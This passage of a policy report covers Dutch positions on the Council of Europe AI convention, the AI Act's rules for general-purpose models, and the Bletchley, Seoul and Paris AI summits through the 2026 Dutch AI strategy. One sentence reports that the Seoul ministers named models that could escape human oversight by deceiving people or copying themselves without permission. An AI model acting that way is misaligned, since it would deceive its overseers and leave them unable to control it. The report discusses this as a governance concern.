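Several other member states also found the legal basis for a full mandate too weak, and many wanted to keep their right to speak in Strasbourg. A paper by the Council of the European Union from that autumn set out alternative drafts. One approach was to mention only the duty of sincere cooperation between the EU and its members, without stating that they shared competence. The paper also includes the argument that the treaty should leave out national security altogether, because the AI Act did.

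On 21 November 2022, the Council of the EU gave the Commission a narrower negotiating mandate than it had requested. According to the Tweede Kamer, the Commission could negotiate on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, while member states kept the final decision on national powers such as national security. The cabinet had also asked for a substantive legal basis, and *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) cites Article 114, the EU's general power to harmonise the internal market. Article 114 is also the main legal basis of the AI Act, a point the Commission later relied on.

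On paper, the Netherlands had got most of what it wanted. It had also asked for a clear definition of where EU competence ended, but seems to have been less successful in getting one. When members of the liberal party VVD asked in 2023 which parts of the treaty fell outside exclusive EU competence, the only concrete example in the answer was national security.

In practice, the Commission drafted a position, the member states agreed on it in Council working groups and in coordination meetings before and during the Strasbourg sessions, and the Commission presented it. Dutch officials attended the sessions and could speak, but only in line with the agreed position. Even on national security, member states looked for a common position first.

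The cabinet thought this gave the Netherlands more influence than it would have had alone. It said that Dutch officials often spoke at the coordination meetings and that the Commission generally took their input into account. Outsiders cannot check these claims, because the EU's negotiating papers were not public and the positions of other parties were confidential. Parliament also had less information than it did on the AI Act. For Council of Europe treaties, it receives a quarterly list of ongoing negotiations, and ministers may add details by letter.

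The warning about unfinished EU rules proved right. The committee in Strasbourg had to change its plans several times to avoid conflicting obligations for EU members. It began with the topics on which the EU's position depended least on the AI Act, which were the final clauses, the preamble, supervision and international cooperation. It took up principles and remedies only in April 2023.

### Dutch aims in Strasbourg

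In its June 2023 answers, the cabinet confirmed that it wanted a treaty consistent with the AI Act, strong human-rights guarantees that still left room for innovation, and as many signatures as possible from outside Europe.

The cabinet wanted the convention to be consistent with the AI Act, including in its definition of AI, so that no system would count as AI under only one of them. To support innovation, it also wanted room to try out new systems safely. Article 13 of the final treaty encourages parties to set up controlled test environments under official supervision, closely resembling the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes.

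The cabinet reasoned that everyone already has a right to an effective remedy, whether or not an authority has used AI, but that people can hardly use this right if they don't know how a system worked or that it played a role. So the Netherlands wanted to attach transparency duties to the treaty's article on remedies. The final Article 14 does this by requiring parties to document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, and to give it to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the people affected. Parties must also offer an effective way to complain. Because the talks were confidential, it is impossible to say how much of this was due to the Netherlands.

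The cabinet was more cautious about the police. It wanted investigators to have enough room to use AI against crime, with suitable safeguards, and expected they would eventually need AI to fight crimes committed with AI. Experts from the police and the public prosecution service helped prepare the Dutch contribution.

Volt, a pro-European party, asked the cabinet whether the Netherlands already met its obligation to protect the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights and, in future, in the new treaty. The cabinet answered that the Netherlands would not yet comply with the new treaty and that the AI Act was an important step towards compliance. It did not say where Dutch law or practice fell short.

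This is an unusually frank admission, but it does not fit well with the assessment of 2022. The main Dutch argument for a separate seat was that the treaty covers more than the AI Act. If so, the AI Act alone cannot bring a country into line with the treaty. The cabinet promised only to examine, where necessary, whether it could add national rules. The answers also do not mention the benefits scandal, although the responsible state secretary, van Huffelen, had strongly emphasised it in Brussels the year before.

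### Private companies and national security

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Each party must declare its choice and may change it at any time. Norway chose to apply the obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures.

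Critics objected that this was a strange gap in a human-rights treaty about a technology developed and sold mostly by companies. The text requires only that the other measures conform to the treaty's object and purpose. A person whom a bank or an employer treats unfairly could therefore have quite different protection in one country than in another, even if both had joined the treaty.

The case for the compromise is that a stricter treaty might have attracted fewer countries and lost the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based. Countries that join must at least do something about private-sector risks and report on it, while those that stay out have no duties under the treaty.

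The Dutch position is documented only for an early stage of the negotiations. In June 2023 the cabinet supported the first draft's duties on both public and private use of AI, and was examining whether they went far enough. The negotiators had not yet discussed the chapters containing those duties. The public record does not show whether the Netherlands later resisted the compromise or accepted it for the sake of wider participation, and two of its own aims conflicted on this point. People in the EU lose relatively little from the compromise, since the AI Act applies to companies anyway.

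Negotiators reached a similar compromise on national security. Under Article 3(2), parties don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights. National defence is outside the treaty altogether, because the Council of Europe has no powers in that field.

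The objection to the security exception is that surveillance is among the uses of AI that most threaten rights, and that the treaty does not define national security, which leaves governments some freedom to decide how far the exception goes. Its defenders can reply that existing human-rights law still applies and that many states would not have accepted outside scrutiny of their intelligence services. The Dutch cabinet stressed in 2023 that national security was a matter for each member state, but did not say how broad the exception should be.

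Neither compromise would have affected the model the tax authority used to check benefit claims, because the tax authority is a public body. The benefits scandal is relevant to the treaty's rules for public bodies, which were the least disputed part.

### Signature and ratification

The Council of Europe adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, four days before the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act. In June the Commission proposed that the EU sign the convention, and returned to its original view of competence. The European Commission's *Voorstel voor een Besluit van de Raad inzake de ondertekening* (2024) argues that the convention and the AI Act now have the same scope, including the exceptions for security, defence and research. The Commission concluded that the EU therefore had exclusive competence and that only the EU, not its member states, could become a party.

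The claim that the AI Act and the convention have the same scope is slightly overstated. Public authorities use plenty of AI that is not on the Act's high-risk list but could still affect people's rights, and the Commission relied on other EU laws as well as the Act to implement the convention. But as the Commission reads the case law, EU law only has to cover most of an agreement's subject matter, so a few gaps would not be enough for the Dutch argument to succeed.

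The Netherlands had also weakened that argument by securing the provisions it wanted in the AI Act on complaints, information and impact assessments. These made the Act more like the treaty and left less for member states to negotiate themselves.

Commission vice-president Věra Jourová signed the convention for the EU in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eunews reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen celebrated by writing that the AI Act was going global. This was close to the view of the treaty that the Dutch cabinet had hoped other countries would not take.

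The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026). In a declaration, the EU chose to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies through the AI Act. Soon afterwards, the Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the EU and 20 states, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, as signatories to the *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*. Despite the wish for a mixed treaty, neither the Netherlands nor any other EU member state has signed in its own name. The database's latest logged change, dated 29 June 2026, is Albania's signature.

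The EU is also the only signatory to have ratified the convention, which is therefore not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. As long as the EU's 27 member states leave ratification to the Union, the three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. The flexible rules for companies may have helped to attract signatures from outside Europe, but none of those countries has ratified.

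The Netherlands got its seat during the negotiations but not the mixed treaty that was supposed to follow. The convention would have allowed a mixed treaty, since it is open to all Council of Europe members and Article 27 sets out how parties that belong to the EU should apply EU rules among themselves. In January 2025 the Tractatenblad still noted that the Dutch parliament would have to approve the convention before it could bind the Kingdom, although this may be standard wording.

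Once the treaty is in force, it will bind the Netherlands indirectly, since agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states. But the EU, as the party, will hold the seat in the Conference of the Parties, and the Dutch will have to work through its delegation. The treaty may not cover the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom, because the EU's declaration limits it to territories where the EU treaties apply, and most EU law does not apply on islands such as Bonaire and Curaçao.

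## The Bletchley Declaration and Dutch policy on the most capable models

Unlike the AI Act and the Framework Convention, the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 creates no legal duties. It was issued at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park, and it deals mainly with "frontier" AI. The term covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

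### What the declaration commits countries to

Twenty-eight countries, including the Netherlands, the United States and China, agreed with the EU to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They promise to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and to develop their own policies on them, which may differ by country. They also promise to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. They state that developers of frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

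The countries say fairly bluntly in the declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not, and they are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They discuss human rights in more general terms. They acknowledge that organisations already use AI in areas such as housing, employment and justice, that this poses significant risks, and that human rights, fairness and bias need attention. They call these issues critically important, but the agenda at the end of the declaration is about frontier AI.

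No body supervises compliance with the declaration, and the words "as appropriate" weaken its main promise to act. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* called the declaration a letter of intent and criticised the lack of clear steps towards regulation. But the organisers had only ten weeks to prepare the summit, and China or the United States might well have refused to sign a stricter text.

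### The Dutch part in the summit

Van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, attended for the Netherlands. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* quotes her on the closed discussions, where AI companies had presented safety policies that she thought sounded very nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She said companies wanted more time to test their models before regulation, but also wanted to release them because only ordinary users could test them properly. This gave her little comfort. She wanted governments to regulate as fast as they could, with more voluntary commitments in the meantime but not as "the endgame". She also asked for more trade unions, workers and people from the Global South at future summits.

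Her remark about homework is consistent with her earlier call for certification. It applies equally to the self-checks in the AI Act, which her government later voted for.

The cabinet seems to have told parliament little about the summit. In its answers to written questions on 20 October 2023, less than two weeks beforehand, it discussed the most capable models at some length but did not mention the summit. In January 2024 it named the Council of Europe's AI committee, the G7 and the United Nations to parliament as the international bodies that mattered for generative AI. A letter of December 2025 mentions in one sentence that the Netherlands took part in the summit at ministerial level. The declaration created no legal duties, which may explain why the cabinet did not say more.

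The Netherlands was not in the smaller group that discussed model testing on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. France, Germany and Italy were among the ten countries, while the Netherlands was represented only through the EU.

### General-purpose AI in the trilogue

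The answers of 20 October show more clearly what the cabinet wanted. By then the AI Act was in final negotiations, and the Council and the European Parliament disagreed about where in the development chain the rules should apply. For example, one company may train a large model, a second may build a product on it, and a third may use that product to sort job applications.

The Council's rules covered general-purpose AI, which it defined by the range of possible uses. If such a system could serve a high-risk purpose, its provider would have to meet adapted versions of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would work out later. A provider could avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in good faith. Parliament wanted the Act itself to set requirements for "foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data with a great deal of computing power, which others can adapt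 to many tasks.

According to Tweede Kamer records, the cabinet preferred the Council's definition because that definition was based on use. It thought a definition based on the technical model would become outdated. It also argued that the developer of a specific system can sometimes reduce the risks more effectively than the developer of the underlying model. The cabinet saw a gap in Parliament's text, which did not regulate people who used a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose without modifying it.

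The benefits scandal supports the focus on use, since the harm from the tax authority's model came from what officials did with its results. But the Council text had a gap, because a model maker could avoid the requirements through its terms of use. The cabinet described this exemption to parliament without criticising it.

The cabinet thought rules on use were not enough. It wanted more transparency along the development chain, so that companies building on someone else's model could do so responsibly. It believed this would make innovation easier for everyone further down the chain without slowing down the model makers. It also thought some complex general-purpose systems carry risks in any context, and wanted requirements for these systems or possibly for the models behind them. It suggested monitoring, compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct, external audits, or checks by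 supervisors.

These options vary widely in strictness, and the cabinet did not choose between them. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Such self-regulation was on the Dutch list, but so were outside audits and supervision. In October, the PVV had asked the cabinet to side with Germany, which had circulated a non-paper on the subject in September. The cabinet replied that it knew the paper, that negotiating positions were confidential, and that it would compare any new proposals with its own view.

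There seems to be no public record of which side the Netherlands took in November. Its October position was vague enough to fit either side. Van Huffelen's remarks at Bletchley suggest that she, at least, would have wanted binding rules.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that included binding duties. Providers of all general-purpose models must give technical documentation to businesses that build on those models. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risks", must also evaluate their models and monitor serious incidents. Codes of practice set out the details, and the Commission's new AI Office enforces the rules.

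The Dutch government's *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024) describes this outcome as in line with the Dutch position. That is mostly fair, since the cabinet got the transparency along the chain that it wanted, and duties for the most powerful models that apply regardless of use. But the Act regulates models as well as systems, and Article 51 presumes that a model poses a systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. This is the kind of technical threshold the cabinet had worried about, although the Commission can adjust it.

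### Two ideas of risk

In the benefits scandal, officials using a fairly simple model violated people's rights, and investigators could later count the victims. The Bletchley Declaration is about a different risk, that the abilities of the most capable models could lead to far greater harm. Much of this was still conjecture in 2023. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, told the summit that nobody in the room knew for sure whether the next jumps in computing power would lead to new harms.

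Some of these dangers are less remote now. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for the digital economy, told parliament in August that attackers can use advanced models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities much faster and on a larger scale than before.

The Dutch cabinet tried to cover both ideas in its vision on generative AI, which it sent to parliament on 17 January 2024. The vision's four principles are that generative AI should be safe, be fair, promote human wellbeing and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity. According to the OECD, safety includes preventing misuse, accidents and systemic risks, and fairness includes equal opportunities and non-discrimination.

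The cover letter also raises both kinds of risk, warning that biased training data can lead to unequal treatment and that generative AI could disrupt vital processes. But it describes systemic risk in much milder terms than the declaration does, and includes growing social and economic inequality. The letter does not mention the benefits scandal. It also does not mention catastrophic harm, although Van Huffelen signed it eleven weeks after Bletchley.

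The cabinet could easily combine the two ideas on paper because it did not have to rank them. The letter leaves the next government to decide on possible new measures and how to pay for them.

Those who think the two concerns compete can point to criticism of the summit. Trade unions and civil society groups called it a missed opportunity, partly because it focused on speculative future risks rather than harms that were already happening. A government also has a limited number of people who understand AI, so assigning some to test models for knowledge of weapons leaves fewer to check a benefits agency's algorithm.

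The remedies also differ. In reactions that the University of Oxford (2023) collected after the summit, one scholar said that problems such as bias in public services and easier access to biochemical weapons all need different solutions. Testing a frontier model would not have revealed that the Dutch tax authority used citizenship as a risk indicator, and a fundamental-rights assessment at a benefits agency will not show whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon.

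The two aims arguably support each other because they share a weakness. The organisation behind a system often judges its own work, while outsiders lack the information to check it. Independent testing and good documentation help with both problems. The development chain also connects the two aims. If a public body builds a fraud-detection tool on a general-purpose model, bias in the model may carry over into the tool, and the agency will struggle to find it without information from the developer. The Dutch demand for transparency along the chain therefore served both aims, and is perhaps the best evidence that the cabinet's position was coherent.

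The AI Act deals with both kinds of risk in one law, but staff and ministers' attention are harder to divide between them. Since 2024, Europe's dependence on foreign AI has been a third concern competing for the same staff and attention.

### The later summits

The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the participants in the leaders' declaration of 21 May and the ministers' statement of the next day. The leaders' declaration came from the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley, and the Netherlands was not among them. The Netherlands joined the ministers' statement, along with 26 other countries and the EU.

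The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration in describing severe risks, naming models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They intended, again without legal obligation, to work with companies and researchers on thresholds above which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

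At that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the Netherlands took part at ministerial level and signed the closing statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The UK had started the summit series, and *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes its change of course as having major global implications for AI safety.

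In the same letter of December 2025, the Dutch cabinet wrote that it was still considering whether to take part in the New Delhi summit of February 2026 (Dutch government, 2025). It discussed the summits under cooperation with the Global South, not under safety. It also noted the prominent role of the Dutch scholar Haroon Sheikh in the expert panel that publishes international reports on AI safety. His role may be a more lasting contribution to the Bletchley process than the Dutch signatures.

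### From the advisory council to the 2026 strategy

The December letter was a reply to the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), which had advised the cabinet on AI in foreign policy. The council wanted the Netherlands to hold on to existing EU rules, lead a group of European countries in building alternative AI capacity, and take a leading role in several international bodies. The cabinet fully endorsed the council's analysis, but its assessment of the Digital Omnibus, dated the same day, left room for a short delay to some of the EU rules.

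Much of the letter is about the rivalry between the United States and China. It also cites the Dutch security services, which expected AI to strengthen nearly all existing threats to the country. On human rights, the cabinet wanted as many countries as possible to join the Framework Convention and was trying out the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect rights. The cabinet put off choosing which initiatives to lead until a forthcoming strategy.

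Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026), the ministers for foreign affairs and foreign trade and the state secretary, sent that strategy to parliament on 3 July 2026. It carried out a motion from May 2024. In its announcement, the Dutch government gave three lines of action:

- Diplomacy in Brussels and worldwide, with investment in diplomats' knowledge of AI.
- New coalitions with like-minded countries to protect shared values, prevent misuse and strengthen innovation.
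- Stronger European AI capacity and infrastructure.

The three goals of the Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* are competitiveness, sovereignty, and the responsible and safe use of AI.

The strategy's firmest aim for advanced AI is to secure access to it. The need for this had become clear on 12 June 2026, when the US company Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an American export-control decision. Aerdts later confirmed that users had abruptly lost access, that the cabinet had received no warning, and that Europe had no comparable models. By then the restrictions had ended, and she expected little damage to Dutch businesses because good alternatives had remained available. The cabinet has also expressed interest, with reservations, in a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a public-private body to develop frontier AI.

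The promises on safety are more tentative. The cabinet will explore international oversight of powerful computing infrastructure with like-minded countries. It will seek links with an international network for testing advanced AI, which grew out of the leaders' meeting in Seoul. It will also examine whether a Dutch AI safety institute is desirable and feasible, a question still open more than two and a half years after Bletchley. In June the government told parliament that it was still assessing how best to secure technical AI knowledge within government.

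Access and safety can conflict, because a government that depends on a few foreign suppliers has less freedom to be strict with them. The strategy identifies some leverage in the EU's 450 million relatively wealthy consumers and in the Netherlands' indispensable role in the chip industry through companies such as ASML, which makes chip-production machines. The country's position in the chip industry could give it more influence over computing infrastructure than most of the countries at Bletchley have, but so far the cabinet has committed only to exploring the idea.

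On human rights, the cabinet promises to promote the AI Act, the Framework Convention and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as international reference points. It wants to use the Dutch chairmanship of the Council of Europe in 2027 to win over more countries. It will also raise discrimination in international talks, support civil society organisations and present the Dutch algorithm register as an example, a slightly awkward choice because registration is often voluntary. The strategy mentions neither the benefits scandal nor the Bletchley Declaration.

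It also contains no budget or staff numbers. The cabinet promises training for diplomats and a progress report every two years, but does not say what either will cost. Members of parliament asked Aerdts to reconsider an earlier decision that there was no money in the budget to join a European tender for "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. She answered that the cabinet still wanted the market to finance the centres entirely.
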